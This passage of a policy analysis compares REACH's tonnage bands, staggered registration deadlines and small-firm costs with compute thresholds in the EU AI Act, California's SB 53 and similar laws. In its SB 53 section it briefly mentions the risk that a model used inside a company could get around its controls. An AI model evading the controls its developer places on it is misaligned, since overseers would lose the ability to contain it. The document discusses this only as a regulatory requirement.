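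### The levels in AI laws

AI laws have fewer steps, and the steps are not all based on compute.

| Law and level | Who it covers | Main duties | Status in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, about 10^23 operations | Providers of general-purpose AI models | Technical documentation, information for companies that build on the model, a copyright policy and a public summary of the training content | Duties are law; the figure is an indication in Commission guidelines |
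| EU AI Act, above 10^25 operations | Providers of systemic-risk models | All of the above, plus notifying the Commission, testing the model, reducing systemic risks, reporting serious incidents and protecting the model from theft | Law; the provider can contest the presumption of systemic risk |
| California's SB 53, above 10^26 operations | Frontier developers | A short public report on each new model, and reports of critical safety incidents | Law |
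| California's SB 53, above 10^26 operations and $500 million in annual revenue | Large frontier developers | All of the above, plus a public safety framework, summaries of risk assessments and regular reports on internal use | Law |
| New York's RAISE Act, above 10^26 operations | Large developers | Published safety protocols and incident reports | Law |
| Illinois's frontier AI law | Developers of the most powerful models | Transparency, safety frameworks and incident reports | Law |
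| Bills in Congress, including the revised FRONTIER Act | Nobody unless Congress passes them | None yet | Proposed |

The AI Act has two levels of duties, and the upper one adds to the lower, as in REACH's bands. The lower duties are mostly about information. A provider has to explain to the authorities how it built the model, and tell other companies enough to use it properly. The Act exempts providers of many freely available open-source models from those two duties, but not if the model poses a systemic risk.

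The figure of 10^23 operations is a looser test than any of REACH's tonnage bands. The Commission's guidelines treat it as a sign that a model is probably general-purpose, if the model can also generate language, or images or video from text. A chess program trained with more than 10^23 operations would not qualify, because it does only one thing. REACH's one-tonne floor does not depend on a judgement about what a substance can do.

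The duties that most resemble toxicity testing apply at the upper level, 10^25. The provider must evaluate its model, including by trying to provoke harmful behaviour, and must assess and reduce any systemic risks. The Act refers to standardised protocols and the state of the art instead of listing tests as REACH's annexes do, so what counts as an adequate evaluation can change without an amendment.

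### Two classes of developer in California

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) sets the same compute threshold for both of its classes of developer and separates them by revenue. A frontier developer is anyone who has trained a model with more than 10^26 operations, or has begun training one and intends to use that much. It becomes a large frontier developer if it and its affiliates had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year.

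A frontier developer's duties are modest. When it releases a new model, it must publish a report with seven items, including the release date, supported languages, intended uses and a way to contact the company. Most developers would publish much of this anyway. A frontier developer must also report critical safety incidents to California's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days, or alert an appropriate authority within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. It may not make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, defined as the risk of contributing to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, in a single incident of certain kinds.

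A large frontier developer must also write, publish and follow a frontier AI framework describing how it assesses and limits catastrophic risks. The framework must cover ten topics, including cybersecurity, the use of outside evaluators, and the risk that a model used inside the company could get around its controls. The developer must review the framework every year and explain any material change within 30 days. Its report on each new model must summarise the risk assessments and their results. Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule, the developer must also send the state a summary of the risks from its internal use of models.

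This framework contains a second set of tiers, which the developer designs. SB 53 requires the framework to describe the thresholds the developer uses to decide whether a model has dangerous capabilities, and permits "multiple-tiered thresholds". For instance, a company might strengthen security once a model can help an expert design a pathogen, and again once it can help a novice. California's two legal classes can therefore lead to many levels of precaution, but companies may set different thresholds. REACH sets the tonnage at which fish tests start, so companies cannot choose their own.

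*Regulating the Frontier* (2026), a report from the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, describes the laws in California, New York and Illinois as a group built around transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting. The laws differ in detail. For example, the terms announced when New York's governor signed the RAISE Act in December 2025 gave large developers 72 hours to report an incident, compared with California's usual 15 days.

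### Four models on the AI ladder

The compute thresholds are far apart. The 8-billion-parameter model in the earlier example took 7.2 × 10^23 operations to train. If its developer sells it in the EU, the developer must provide documentation, a copyright policy and a summary of the training content, but California's law does not apply. A model trained with 9 × 10^24 operations, more than 12 times as many, carries the same duties unless the Commission singles it out for additional ones.

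The 405-billion-parameter model, at 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP, passes the EU's higher threshold. Its provider must notify the Commission and take on the full set of evaluation, incident and security duties. California still requires nothing under SB 53.

A developer that trains a model with 2 × 10^26 operations has passed every compute threshold in the table, so its duties in California then depend on its revenue. A developer with revenue of $100 million must publish the short report and watch for incidents, while one with revenue of $600 million needs the framework, the risk summaries and the reports on internal use, even if the two models are identical.

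Each REACH band starts at ten times the tonnage of the one below, up to 1,000 tonnes. The AI Act's two compute thresholds are a hundredfold apart, and the lower one brings no duty to test for danger, so a developer goes from describing its model to evaluating it for catastrophic misuse in one step. SB 53 has a single compute threshold, and a small company that crosses it may never have to publish the results of a safety test.

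### What a middle tier adds

Dividing the requirements among more tiers makes each increase smaller. If REACH applied the top band's requirements from a single threshold, a company that crossed it would face about €703,000 in tests at once, on the 2020 figures. With four bands, the largest increase is €399,000, and it comes at 1,000 tonnes, a volume over which the company can spread the cost. Smaller increases also give a company just below a threshold less reason to hold back its sales.

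Intermediate tests also produce evidence that can guide later ones. A 28-day animal study may show liver damage, so the company and ECHA know what to look for in a 90-day study. At the AI Act's lower level, the documents show the Commission how much compute a provider used and how it built the model, but nobody has to check whether the model can help with a cyberattack. The Commission can designate a smaller model as a systemic risk, but the lower duties give it little of the evidence it would need. A middle tier that required a few inexpensive capability tests could supply that evidence before the full duties apply.

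The comparison with chemicals is weaker here because a solvent can move up through the bands as its sales grow, while a training run usually takes a model straight to its final tier. A developer might move up through the tiers if each of its models is larger than the last. A small company could then learn how to run safety tests before it has to run all of them, though a newcomer with enough money could still start in the top tier.

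A middle tier also depends on having tests worth requiring. Laboratories can run a standard fish test on thousands of substances and compare the results because regulators have agreed on the method. A test of whether a model can help with hacking may become too easy within a year, and a developer can get a low score by making little effort to bring out the model's abilities. If lawmakers write such a test into a statute, the law may keep requiring it after it is outdated. Letting developers choose their own tests, as California does, avoids that problem but makes the results harder to compare.

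### What it costs to run

Every extra threshold gives an agency another boundary to police. Suppose two reasonable ways of counting operations can differ by a factor of two in either direction. Any model between half and twice the threshold is then in doubt. This fourfold range covers about 30 percent of the distance from 10^23 to 10^25 on a logarithmic scale. If lawmakers added a threshold at 10^24, the zones of doubt would cover about 60 percent of that distance. Twice as many models could be in dispute if training runs were spread evenly along that scale.

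The agency also has to handle the reports that developers in each tier submit. SB 53 requires the Office of Emergency Services to set up one channel for incident reports, open to all frontier developers and the public, and a separate confidential one for large developers' summaries of internal risks. Only staff with a specific need may see the summaries. Somebody must also establish whether a developer and its affiliates passed $500 million in revenue the year before. This takes little work while only a handful of companies are involved, but a middle tier would bring in smaller developers less used to filing such reports, and the agency would have to write guidance and answer questions for them. ECHA's guide for small firms is about 130 pages long and covers only the two lower tonnage bands.

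Changing a tier's duties can take longer than applying them. REACH gave the Commission until June 2014 to decide whether suppliers of carcinogens and similar substances should also write safety reports at 1–10 tonnes. The Commission ordered a study in 2014, another followed in 2017, and a third used the registrations that arrived by the 2018 deadline. The first two studies had to simulate data on low-volume substances because companies had not yet registered them. When the Commission published its review in October 2020, the change would have affected 294 substances, 209 of which already had safety reports from larger suppliers. The revision that would have settled the matter ended in April 2026, almost twelve years after the original deadline, and the safety report requirement still starts at 10 tonnes.

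## Staggered deadlines, with the largest producers first

A company's tonnage also determined when it had to register a substance that was already on the market. Companies that made or imported 1,000 tonnes or more a year had until 30 November 2010, three and a half years after REACH took effect. A company with a few tonnes of an ordinary chemical had until 31 May 2018. Neither the AI Act nor California's SB 53 gives smaller developers more time to comply than larger ones.

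### Article 23

Under Article 23 of REACH, the main registration rules, including "no data, no market", did not apply to phase-in substances until certain dates.

| Last day to register | Phase-in substances, by yearly tonnage per company |
|---|---|
| 30 November 2010 | All substances from 1,000 tonnes; those very toxic to aquatic life, with possible long-term effects, from 100 tonnes; carcinogens, mutagens and reproductive toxicants from 1 tonne |
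| 31 May 2013 | All other substances from 100 tonnes |
| 31 May 2018 | All other substances from 1 tonne |

A threshold applied to any company that reached it "at least once after 1 June 2007". If an importer's yearly tonnage, as REACH then calculated it, reached 1,000 in 2008 and fell to 300 by 2010, the importer still had to meet the first deadline. Two companies could also have deadlines years apart for the same substance. A producer of 5,000 tonnes of a solvent had to register in 2010, while an importer of 40 tonnes could wait until 2018 and then pay for access to the producer's data.

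The largest companies had the least time, and they had to submit the most data because the top tonnage band requires all four annexes. They could meet the deadline partly because REACH required them only to propose the long animal studies by then, not finish them.

### Pre-registration

To use these dates, a company had to pre-register each substance between 1 June and 1 December 2008. Pre-registration was free and required the company's name, the substance, and the expected tonnage band and deadline. A company that missed the window had to stop making or importing the substance until it submitted a full dossier (ECHA, *Companies submitted over 2 million pre-registrations by the deadline*, 2008). Firms that first reached one tonne after 2008 could still pre-register within six months if their deadline was at least a year away, according to *Pre-registration*, guidance from Ireland's Health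 and Safety Authority.

The procedure also served to connect companies that had pre-registered the same substance. ECHA's system put them in touch, and the Chemical Industries Association explains that they then formed a group to share data, called a substance information exchange forum.

The European Commission had expected between 180,000 and 200,000 pre-registrations, according to Chemistry World. ECHA received about 2.75 million, from 65,000 companies and for about 150,000 substances, according to *REACH: ECHA publishes list of pre-registered substances* on the trade site Chemeurope. Late submissions averaged around 200,000 a day, about as many as the Commission had expected in six months. The agency drew up a backup plan to accept the information by email.

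ECHA attributed the large number of pre-registrations mainly to companies that submitted every existing substance, and to companies in the same supply chain that each pre-registered a chemical as a precaution. By September 2008, two companies had pre-registered the entire European inventory, according to European Rubber Journal's *Pre-register for REACH, only if you intend to register* (2008). The inventory has about 100,000 entries, so those two companies alone could account for all the pre-registrations the Commission had forecast. ECHA objected that these bulk submissions made the list much less useful for finding partners, and began requiring approval for files of more than 10,000 substances.

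Companies had good reason to pre-register any substance they might need, because pre-registration was free and a company that left out a substance it later needed would have to stop selling it. By the end of the final round, ECHA had fewer than one registration for every 30 pre-registrations. An AI regulator that gave extra time to any developer who filed a free notice of a planned training run could likewise expect many notices for runs that never happened, because a developer considering ten possible runs would file for all ten.

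### Hazard ahead of volume

The first deadline had two exceptions for dangerous substances that could bring a company's date forward by more than seven years. An importer of 2 tonnes of a known carcinogen had to register by November 2010, the same deadline as for a producer of 5,000 tonnes of an ordinary solvent. An importer of 2 tonnes of that solvent had until May 2018. The exceptions changed only the deadline, so the carcinogen's importer still had to submit just the data required for its own tonnage band.

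They added little to the first round's workload. ECHA's *Evaluation under REACH Progress Report 2013* (2014) breaks down 19,772 dossiers from the 2010 round by tonnage, and only 2,221, or 11 percent, were for less than 1,000 tonnes. Even 11 percent may overstate their effect, since companies could register before their deadline.

But Article 23's exceptions applied only to substances that met the criteria for classification as dangerous under an older directive, and many existing chemicals had never been tested. A company importing 5 tonnes of an untested substance could wait until 2018 if there was no evidence to classify it, even if it caused cancer. The exceptions therefore could not give priority to the unknown hazards that it was REACH's larger purpose to discover.

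The closest counterpart in AI was the US executive order of October 2023, which required developers to report to the federal government on models trained with more than 10^26 operations, but lowered the threshold to 10^23 for models trained primarily on biological sequence data, such as DNA and protein sequences. REACH also lowered its threshold by a factor of a thousand for carcinogens, from 1,000 tonnes to 1. A model with 7 billion parameters trained on 3 trillion units of DNA would take about 6 × (7 × 10^9) × (3 × 10^12) = 1.3 × 10^23 operations, which is above the biological threshold but only about one eight-hundredth of the general one. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

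REACH identified danger from evidence about each substance, whereas the executive order relied on the subject matter of the training data, which a developer knows before training begins. The order could therefore cover a model that nobody had tested, but it was less precise. Its lower threshold applied equally to a model for designing detergent enzymes and one for designing viruses, but not to a chatbot trained on every virology textbook, because the chatbot's training data were mostly ordinary text.

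Neither the AI Act nor SB 53 has a lower compute threshold for biology. A model that generates only DNA sequences would probably fall outside the AI Act's general-purpose rules, because it can't produce language, images or video.

### What arrived at each deadline

| Deadline | Dossiers submitted | Existing substances registered for the first time | Forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2010 | 20,723 | 3,483 | About 4,700 substances |
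| 2013 | 9,084 | 2,998 | 3,103 substances |
| 2018 | 33,363 | 7,462 | Up to 60,000 dossiers |

The results come from ECHA (2011), ECHA's *REACH 2013* (2013) and ECHA's *REACH 2018 registration statistics* (2018). The 2010 forecast comes from Chemistry World and the 2018 forecast from ChemistryViews, while the 2013 figure is the number of substances companies had told ECHA they would register. Dossiers came from 3,215 companies for the second deadline and 5,435 for the third. Over the decade, 13,620 companies registered, according to HSA's *21 551 chemicals on EU market now registered*.

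*Registration post 2018* (Braunschweiler, 2018) gives a total of 88,319 registrations for 21,551 substances. These numbers are higher than the three rounds combined, probably because they include substances that were new to the market and never had a later deadline. ECHA had projected 90,000 registration dossiers and 30,000 substances (ICIS, *Fewer chemicals registered than expected in EU as Reach passes final milestone*, 2018). Its projection was nearly right for dossiers but more than a third too high for substances. Companies may have dropped some chemicals to avoid testing them, and others may never have sold in the expected quantities, but the totals don't show how much each contributed to the shortfall.

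Companies predicted their own registrations poorly. After the first deadline, ECHA (2011) found that they had not registered about 1,500 (30 percent) of the substances they had listed in a survey that spring. In 2013 they did not register 933 (30 percent) of the 3,103 substances they had announced, but they registered 828 they had not announced. The total was close to the forecast only because these two errors nearly cancelled.

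The work also arrived unevenly, despite the staggered deadlines. About three-quarters of the dossiers for the 2010 deadline arrived in the last two months before it, and ECHA then had three months to check that they were complete. The 2018 round was larger than the first two combined, but under REACH's order ECHA had already been handling registrations for ten years by then.

### How many dossiers failed

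REACH also requires ECHA to examine a minimum share of the dossiers in each tonnage band more closely, because a completeness check does not cover the quality of their contents. That share was 5 percent until 2020, when Commission Regulation (EU) 2020/507 raised it to 20 percent. By the end of 2013, ECHA had examined, at least in part, 1,130 of the 19,772 dossiers from the first round. It found 69 percent of the evaluated dossiers non-compliant, according to an ECHA statement that Chemeurope reprinted as *Target met for 5% compliance checks of the 2010 registration dossiers* (2014).

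ECHA's progress report, published a month later, gives a slightly different figure of 66 percent, or 888 of 1,348 dossiers. It covers every check since 2009, whichever deadline the dossier was for.

Neither figure applies directly to all registrations. ECHA had used software to find dossiers likely to have problems, and about 70 percent of its checks of the 2010 dossiers focused on particular parts of a file. Geert Dancet, then the agency's executive director, said a high failure rate was therefore no surprise.

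However, ECHA had also picked 175 dossiers at random since 2009, and 122 of them failed. That is 70 percent, with a margin of error of about seven percentage points either way. Because these dossiers were picked at random, the failure rate cannot be explained by ECHA choosing suspicious files. The random checks were more thorough than the targeted ones, which gave ECHA more chances to find a fault, and most of its checks were on high-tonnage dossiers, which contain the most data. Even so, the random checks are good evidence that a large share of the early dossiers had real defects.

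A failed dossier does not mean the substance is dangerous. Dossiers failed mainly because they did not clearly identify the substance or because material was missing, such as studies the registrant had left out without a good reason. Unclear identification is a serious problem because a toxicity study is of little use if nobody can tell which substance it describes.

Most registrants corrected their files when ECHA insisted. In 2013 the agency followed up 222 of its earlier decisions and reported 32 cases to national authorities because the company had still not supplied the requested information. The failure rate among newly checked dossiers was 61 percent in 2013 and, according to *ECHA's annual evaluation report published* (2015), 61 percent again in 2014, when ECHA was still selecting dossiers that showed signs of trouble.

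Almost nothing was known about the smallest registrants. ECHA had checked 3 of the 727 first-round dossiers at 1–10 tonnes and 6 of the 481 at 10–100 tonnes.

Under the AI Act and SB 53, companies also write their own safety documents. Experience with REACH suggests that many of these documents will have gaps unless someone reviews them, and that reviewing even one in twenty can take an agency three years.

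### Whether later registrants had it easier

Of the 10,708 substances that companies successfully registered for the 2018 deadline, 3,246 already had a registration. For the 2013 deadline, the figure was 771 of 3,769. A small importer of an already registered substance could join the earlier registrants and buy a share of their data instead of commissioning tests. The other 70 percent of the 2018 substances had no earlier registration, so the extra years had not produced a dossier that importers could join.

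Later registrants also had fewer companies to share costs with. Companies submitted an average of about six dossiers per substance in the 2010 round and about three in the 2018 round. The number varied widely by substance; for example, 214 companies registered ethanol in 2018.

Guidance improved over the years. In its report on its 2013 checks, ECHA marked the advice relevant to registrants at 1–10 tonnes, more than four years before most of them had to file. But companies in the middle tier had to register by May 2013, seven months before ECHA reached its target for checking the first round, so much of what it learned came too late for them. A gap between deadlines helps the next group only if the agency can examine the previous group's work before the next deadline.

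Many firms did not use the time they had. Two years before the final deadline, ECHA thought many were still in "wait-and-see mode", ChemistryViews reported. In 2018, eleven years after the law took effect, ECHA accepted 562 applications from registrants whose test data would not be ready by the deadline. Inspectors later found no valid registration for 77 of 1,193 substances that needed one (6.5 percent), according to an ECHA notice reposted by Chemycal.

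### Britain, Turkey and South Korea

Other countries copied the European schedule and then had trouble keeping to it.

| Jurisdiction | Largest volumes and most hazardous | From 100 tonnes | From 1 tonne |
|---|---|---|---|
| European Union | November 2010 | May 2013 | May 2018 |
| Great Britain | 27 October 2029 | 27 October 2030 | 27 October 2031 |
| Turkey | 31 December 2026, or up to two years later on request | 31 December 2028 | 31 December 2030 |
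| South Korea | End of 2021 | End of 2024 | End of 2027 from 10 tonnes, end of 2030 from 1 tonne |

Britain has changed its deadlines three times. According to the *Summary of responses and government response* (2025) from Defra, the environment ministry, the government set a single deadline in 2019 of October 2021 for every substance previously registered in the EU. In 2020 it replaced this with three deadlines, in 2023, 2025 and 2027, and in 2023 it postponed them to 2026, 2028 and 2030. *The REACH (Amendment) (No. 2) Regulations 2026* (2026), which took effect in August, set the current dates.

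The minister, Emma Hardy, told a parliamentary committee in June that the full requirements would cost industry an estimated £2 billion. Hansard's *Draft REACH (Amendment) (No. 2) Regulations 2026* (2026) records her saying that much of the difficulty was in getting data from former EU partners. Officials needed more time to finish a lighter system, which they expect to cut the one-off cost by about 70 percent.

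The latest change gives three more years to the largest and most hazardous tier, two to the middle tier and one to the smallest. In the consultation, 148 of 210 respondents preferred to keep two years between deadlines, partly so that they could learn from the earlier deadlines. Environmental groups wanted shorter gaps, because long gaps leave the regulator without safety data. The government chose one-year gaps, reasoning that companies would have much less data to obtain under the lighter system.

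Turkey also began with a single deadline, 31 December 2023, and replaced it with three. According to CIRS's *Turkey officially announced to extend the KKDIK registration deadlines*, one reason was that many substances had no lead registrant to submit the common data, or had one that would not finish in time. The new dates, listed in National Law Review, use the same tonnage thresholds and hazard exceptions as Article 23. Companies with an end-of-2026 deadline can now apply to the environment ministry, by 31 December, for an extension to the end of 2028, according to *Kimyasal Kayıt Sistemi'nde Ek Süre Talebi Dönemi Başladı* (2026).

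To get information sooner, the ministry also required every company, whatever its tonnage, to file a temporary registration by 30 September 2026. Companies could leave out data they could not obtain if they explained why. CRAD's *Announcements from MoEUCC regarding KKDİK registrations* (2026) reproduces the order, which was meant to create a national inventory of chemicals. Full dossiers follow by the staggered dates. The temporary registration is more informative than Europe's pre-registration because companies must supply what they know at the start.

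South Korea has kept its four dates but made them more flexible for individual companies. An amended law in force since 12 May 2026 allows submission deadlines to be deferred, according to Freyr's *South Korea Ministry of Climate, Energy and Environment proposes K-REACH decree amendments* (2026). Freyr's *Partial Amendment to the Act on Registration and Evaluation of Chemical Substances* explains that companies that can't agree on how to share the cost of data can ask the minister to mediate and to suspend the submission in the meantime.

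In all three countries, much of the difficulty has been getting companies to agree on who will lead a registration or how much to pay for existing data. AI laws mostly avoid this problem because each developer tests its own model.

### The AI calendars

The AI Act took effect in August 2024, but its duties apply in stages, according to type. Its bans on certain uses, such as social scoring, applied from 2 February 2025. The duties for general-purpose models followed on 2 August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them, including through fines, until 2 August 2026. Models on the market before August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to comply.

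The last rule resembles REACH's treatment of phase-in substances, since it gives existing products more time than new ones. But REACH also set earlier deadlines for larger producers, while this rule does not depend on a model's size. A systemic-risk model released in July 2025 has until August 2027 to comply, while a much smaller general-purpose model released in September 2025 had to comply immediately.

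SB 53, which California's governor signed in September 2025, took effect on a single date, 1 January 2026, for every developer above 10^26 operations. Growing companies still get a short delay, because the $500 million revenue test is based on the previous calendar year. A frontier developer that first passes that figure in 2026 becomes a large frontier developer in January 2027.

After the start date, both laws tie their deadlines mainly to events. Under the AI Act, a provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of reaching 10^25 operations, or of learning that it will. Under SB 53, a developer must publish its report by the time it releases a new model. REACH also ties the deadline to an event for new substances, which a company must register before it makes or imports a tonne in a year. Since the phase-in period ended, it has done the same for all other substances.

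### Decades on the market, or months

Phased deadlines suited existing chemicals because they stay in use for years. A solvent in use in 2007 was likely to still be in use in 2018. The delay prolonged exposure to untested substances, which was a real drawback. But when the dossiers arrived, they still described products that people were using, and a sound toxicity study from 2010 remains useful today.

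Leading AI developers replace their main models within months. REACH's first and last deadlines were seven and a half years apart. With the same gap, a developer in the lowest tier that offered each model for 18 months could release and retire five models before it had to report on any. A long grace period for smaller developers would therefore exempt them in practice.

Even the two extra years that the AI Act gives existing models are long compared with the pace of new releases. DeepSeek released V3 in December 2024 and R1 within a month, but the extra time runs until V3 is two years and eight months old.

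Some models stay in use after the developer has moved on, because users can keep running and modifying copies they have downloaded. V3 is one of many models that anyone can download. These models create a backlog like the one REACH faced, so a later date for existing products makes more sense for them. Even so, the findings of a late assessment are harder to act on for a model than for a chemical. A regulator can ban further sales of a solvent and wait for stocks to run out, but it can't recall a file that thousands of people have copied.

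Going second also helps less in AI. A developer a year behind the leaders can reuse their test methods but not their results, and the methods may be out of date by then. If AI regulators want later developers to learn from earlier ones, they will have to publish findings within months, whereas ECHA took three years to check a twentieth of its first round of registrations.

Postponement also does more harm in AI. Most respondents to the British consultation thought that extra time would do little harm, because the substances were already registered in the EU and their safety data were in use. Most of the same chemicals will still be there to register when the new deadlines arrive. If a government postponed an AI law by three years, many of the models released in the meantime would be out of use before the law applied to them.

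## The one-tonne floor and the small firms it reached

REACH's final deadline, in May 2018, was the first to apply to most companies that handled only a few tonnes of an existing chemical. According to Gubbels, Pelkmans and Schrefler, people had worried about small firms since the European Commission proposed the law in October 2003. In 2015 ECHA expected the final round to bring in many inexperienced registrants, including firms outside the chemical industry. These newcomers would often have to register substances about which little was known, with few or no other companies to share the work.

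### Who registered

The EU counts a company as small or medium-sized (an SME) if it has fewer than 250 employees and either a turnover of at most €50 million or a balance sheet of at most €43 million. A micro company has fewer than 10 employees and a turnover or balance sheet of at most €2 million.

| Deadline | SMEs that registered | Share of companies | Share of registrations |
|---|---|---|---|
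| 2010 | Not given | Not given | 14% |
| 2013 | 1,077 | 34% | 19% |
| 2018 | 1,352 | 25% | 16% |

The 2010 figure comes from ECHA's *Survey of 2013 SME registrants* (2014), and the others come from the statistics ECHA published after each later round.

SMEs made up a smaller share of registrants in 2018 than in 2013, even though the 2018 round was expected to draw in small firms. Their number rose by about a quarter, but the number of large companies rose by almost 90 percent. According to ECHA, large companies filed 27,332 of the 32,515 completed registrations in 2018, or about seven each, while micro companies filed about two each. A big chemical producer may sell hundreds of products, many of them in small amounts, so a low tonnage doesn't reliably indicate a small company. Four months before the deadline, ECHA (2018) noted that the percentage of SMEs was lower than expected.

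These shares are approximate. Companies declared their own size, and they had a reason to claim to be small because SMEs pay lower fees. The agents who register for producers outside the EU, known as only representatives, were also hard to classify. One told ECHA that it could not complete the agency's survey of SMEs because it was larger than the firms it represented. The statistics also omit small firms that gave up a chemical to avoid registering it, so they understate how many small firms the floor affected.

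ECHA's closest figure for newcomers in the last round is the 801 companies that registered for the first time in 2017. Only about 15,000 of the round's 33,363 dossiers had arrived by the end of January 2018, so many more newcomers probably registered in the remaining months.

More is known about the firms that first registered in 2013. ECHA identified 705 such SMEs, about two-thirds of all SMEs in that round, and sent them a questionnaire. Of the 143 that replied, three-quarters had fewer than 50 employees. About 39 percent had less than one half-time employee working on EU chemicals law. Consultants did most of the work of assembling data and submitting dossiers.

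### Importers who did not know what they were buying

The last round also had a larger share of importers. Companies that only imported filed 25 percent of registrations for the 2013 deadline and 43 percent for the 2018 deadline, while the share from companies that only manufactured fell from 40 percent to 23 percent. Another 28 percent of the 2018 registrations came from "only representatives", which register on behalf of manufacturers outside the EU.

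A manufacturer knows its raw materials and can sample its own production line, but a company that imports finished paint may know the product only by its trade name. The supplier's safety data sheet need not list every harmless ingredient, and it often gives a range instead of an exact concentration. If a company imports 30 tonnes of paint containing between 3 and 5 percent of some additive, it is importing between 0.9 and 1.5 tonnes of the additive and can't tell whether it has to register. The supplier may refuse to give the exact figure because the recipe is a trade secret.

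Companies facing exceptional difficulties before the 2018 deadline could apply for special arrangements, and one accepted ground was an importer's trouble getting data on substances in mixtures. Only four companies applied on this ground, and ECHA approved none of them. The low number of applications is weak evidence that the problem was rare, because an importer that did not know a substance was in its paint had no reason to apply, and one that did know could switch to a European supplier or ask the foreign producer to appoint a representative.

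### A fixed cost and a small volume

A toxicity study costs the same whether a company sells two tonnes of a substance or a thousand. If a registration costs F and the company handles V tonnes a year, then

cost per tonne = F ÷ V

A €50,000 dossier costs €25,000 per tonne for a company that sells 2 tonnes a year and €50 per tonne for one that sells 1,000 tonnes. At a price of €10,000 a tonne, the dossier costs the smaller company two and a half years of sales and the larger one 0.5% of a single year's sales.

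Since a company registers once and may sell the substance for many years, what matters to it is whether the profit over that time exceeds the cost. If it earns a margin of m euros per tonne for T years, registration pays when

V > F ÷ (m × T)

If the company earns a margin of €1,000 a tonne, it must sell more than 5 tonnes a year for ten years to more than recover the €50,000 cost of registration. At 2 tonnes a year it would earn €20,000 over that period, so it would do better to drop the product. At a margin of €10,000 a tonne, the break-even volume is half a tonne a year, so every company above REACH's one-tonne floor would register. The chemicals most likely to be dropped are therefore those with both low volumes and low margins.

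A company could also try to pass on the cost. To recover €50,000 over ten years, a company that sells 2 tonnes a year has to add €2.50 to the price of each kilogram, while one that sells 1,000 tonnes a year has to add half a cent. If the two sell the same substance, the small seller will find it hard to raise its price.

A figure of €50,000 is close to what companies spent per dossier in the middle round. *Monitoring the Impacts of REACH on Innovation, Competitiveness and SMEs* (2015), which consultants wrote for the European Commission, estimated the total cost of registering 2,998 substances for the 2013 deadline at about €459 million. That is about €153,000 per substance and €51,000 per dossier submitted.

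The first round, with its 2010 deadline, cost companies about €2.1 billion, according to an industry survey described in the European Commission's *Commission General Report on the operation of REACH* (2018), with a plausible range of €1.1 billion to €4.1 billion. The Commission had forecast €1.15 billion in the same prices. The survey's estimate works out to about €100,000 per dossier. Part of the overrun came from payments between companies for data, which the forecast had left out. These payments cancel out across the industry because they are income for the companies that own the studies, but they are a net cost to a small firm that buys data and has none to sell.

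For the last round, the consultants forecast costs of €228 million for substances at 1–10 tonnes, less than the €295 million originally expected. For those at 10–100 tonnes, they forecast up to €1.14 billion, almost twice the original estimate. They based the €1.14 billion figure on the assumption that companies could not yet rely much on computer predictions or results from similar chemicals in place of tests.

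The testing estimates for polymers given earlier, from a 2020 study, show how burdensome each band's requirements can be for a company that has nobody to share them with.

| Tonnage band | Testing cost | Per tonne at the bottom of the band | Per tonne near the top |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–10 | €37,000 | €37,000 | €3,700 |
| 10–100 | €171,000 | €17,100 | €1,710 |
| 100–1,000 | €304,000 | €3,040 | €304 |
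| 1,000 or more | €703,000 | €703 | No upper limit |

Within a band, the cost per tonne falls as volume grows. It then jumps at the next boundary, and at 10 tonnes it more than quadruples. Even with the tiers, a company at the one-tonne floor pays over 50 times as much per tonne as one at 1,000 tonnes.

### Sharing the tests

The main relief comes from joint registration. Companies that join the lead registrant buy a letter of access, which lets them rely on the studies without owning them. REACH requires the companies to share costs fairly, transparently and without discrimination, and to split them equally if they can't agree on another method.

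Equal shares are simple, but they put companies with small volumes at a disadvantage. Suppose one company makes 70 tonnes of a substance a year and three others import 10 tonnes each. All four are in the 10–100 tonne band and need the same €171,000 of tests.

| Method of sharing | Each 10-tonne importer pays | The 70-tonne producer pays |
|---|---|---|
| Equal shares | €42,750 (€4,275 per tonne) | €42,750 (€611 per tonne) |
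| By volume | €17,100 (€1,710 per tonne) | €119,700 (€1,710 per tonne) |

Each importer saves three-quarters of the cost of testing alone if the four companies split the bill equally, and nine-tenths if they split it by volume. The producer can also argue for equal shares, since all four get the same permission to sell and an importer could later double its sales without needing more data.

ECHA wrote in 2015 that SMEs seemed to bear a disproportionate share of the cost of joint registrations. That same year, the consultants' study for the Commission concluded that some cost-sharing terms used in 2010 were unfair and discriminatory, and that letters of access were a particular problem for small and micro firms.

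The 2013 newcomers gave ECHA a more favourable account. About 70 percent had no difficulty with how their group was run, and only a minority reported problems accessing data or sharing costs. However, many had paid for data they did not need. ECHA's summary gives the number as "62 of respondents", which is 43 percent of those who replied if it is a count, or 62 percent if a percentage sign is missing. Either way, a common complaint was that small firms had to buy a whole data package when the law required only part of it.

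Few of them challenged what they were charged. By January 2017 companies had brought only 61 data-sharing disputes to ECHA since REACH began, according to the European Commission, and an earlier count of 46 amounted to fewer than 1 percent of joint submissions. These counts are a poor measure of how many firms felt overcharged, because groups of more than 70 companies brought some of the disputes, and a firm with a deadline approaching and little staff time may prefer to pay. National authorities reported that companies complained most often about high or unexpected prices, poor communication, a lack of transparency, and the protection of confidential information. In at least one dispute, a company alleged that the lead registrant was refusing it access to keep a competitor out of the market.

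The Commission tightened the data-sharing rules in January 2016. Companies that sell data must now itemise the costs so that a buyer can see which studies it is paying for and how much goes to administration. ECHA can let a newcomer join the registration if it has made every effort to negotiate and the existing registrants still block it. Early reports from industry suggested the change had made prices clearer, especially for SMEs, though a few existing registrants complained about the extra bookkeeping.

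ECHA also blocked a way for companies to avoid sharing. In 2016 about 700 companies had registrations outside the joint submission for their substance, in breach of the law. ECHA's software stopped accepting new separate registrations that January, and the agency wrote to 157 of the existing registrants, saying they would lose their registration numbers unless they joined the joint submission or filed a dispute.

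Sharing helps only if somebody else is registering the substance. Many groups in the last round were small, and ECHA had expected some to consist of a single company. It also saw companies becoming more reluctant to act as lead registrant. A lead has to collect the data, answer the other members' questions and keep the dossier up to date, which is a lot of work for a firm that imports three tonnes a year.

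### Fees and representatives

ECHA's fees are usually a smaller expense. They made up 14 percent of registration costs in the 2013 round, though they accounted for half or more in some simple dossiers from smaller firms. *Commission Regulation (EC) No 340/2008* (2008) sets the fees and reduces them for SMEs and for companies that register jointly. It also waives the fee at 1–10 tonnes if the dossier contains all the Annex VII data, so companies in that band have a financial reason to provide toxicity data rather than submit the lighter file.

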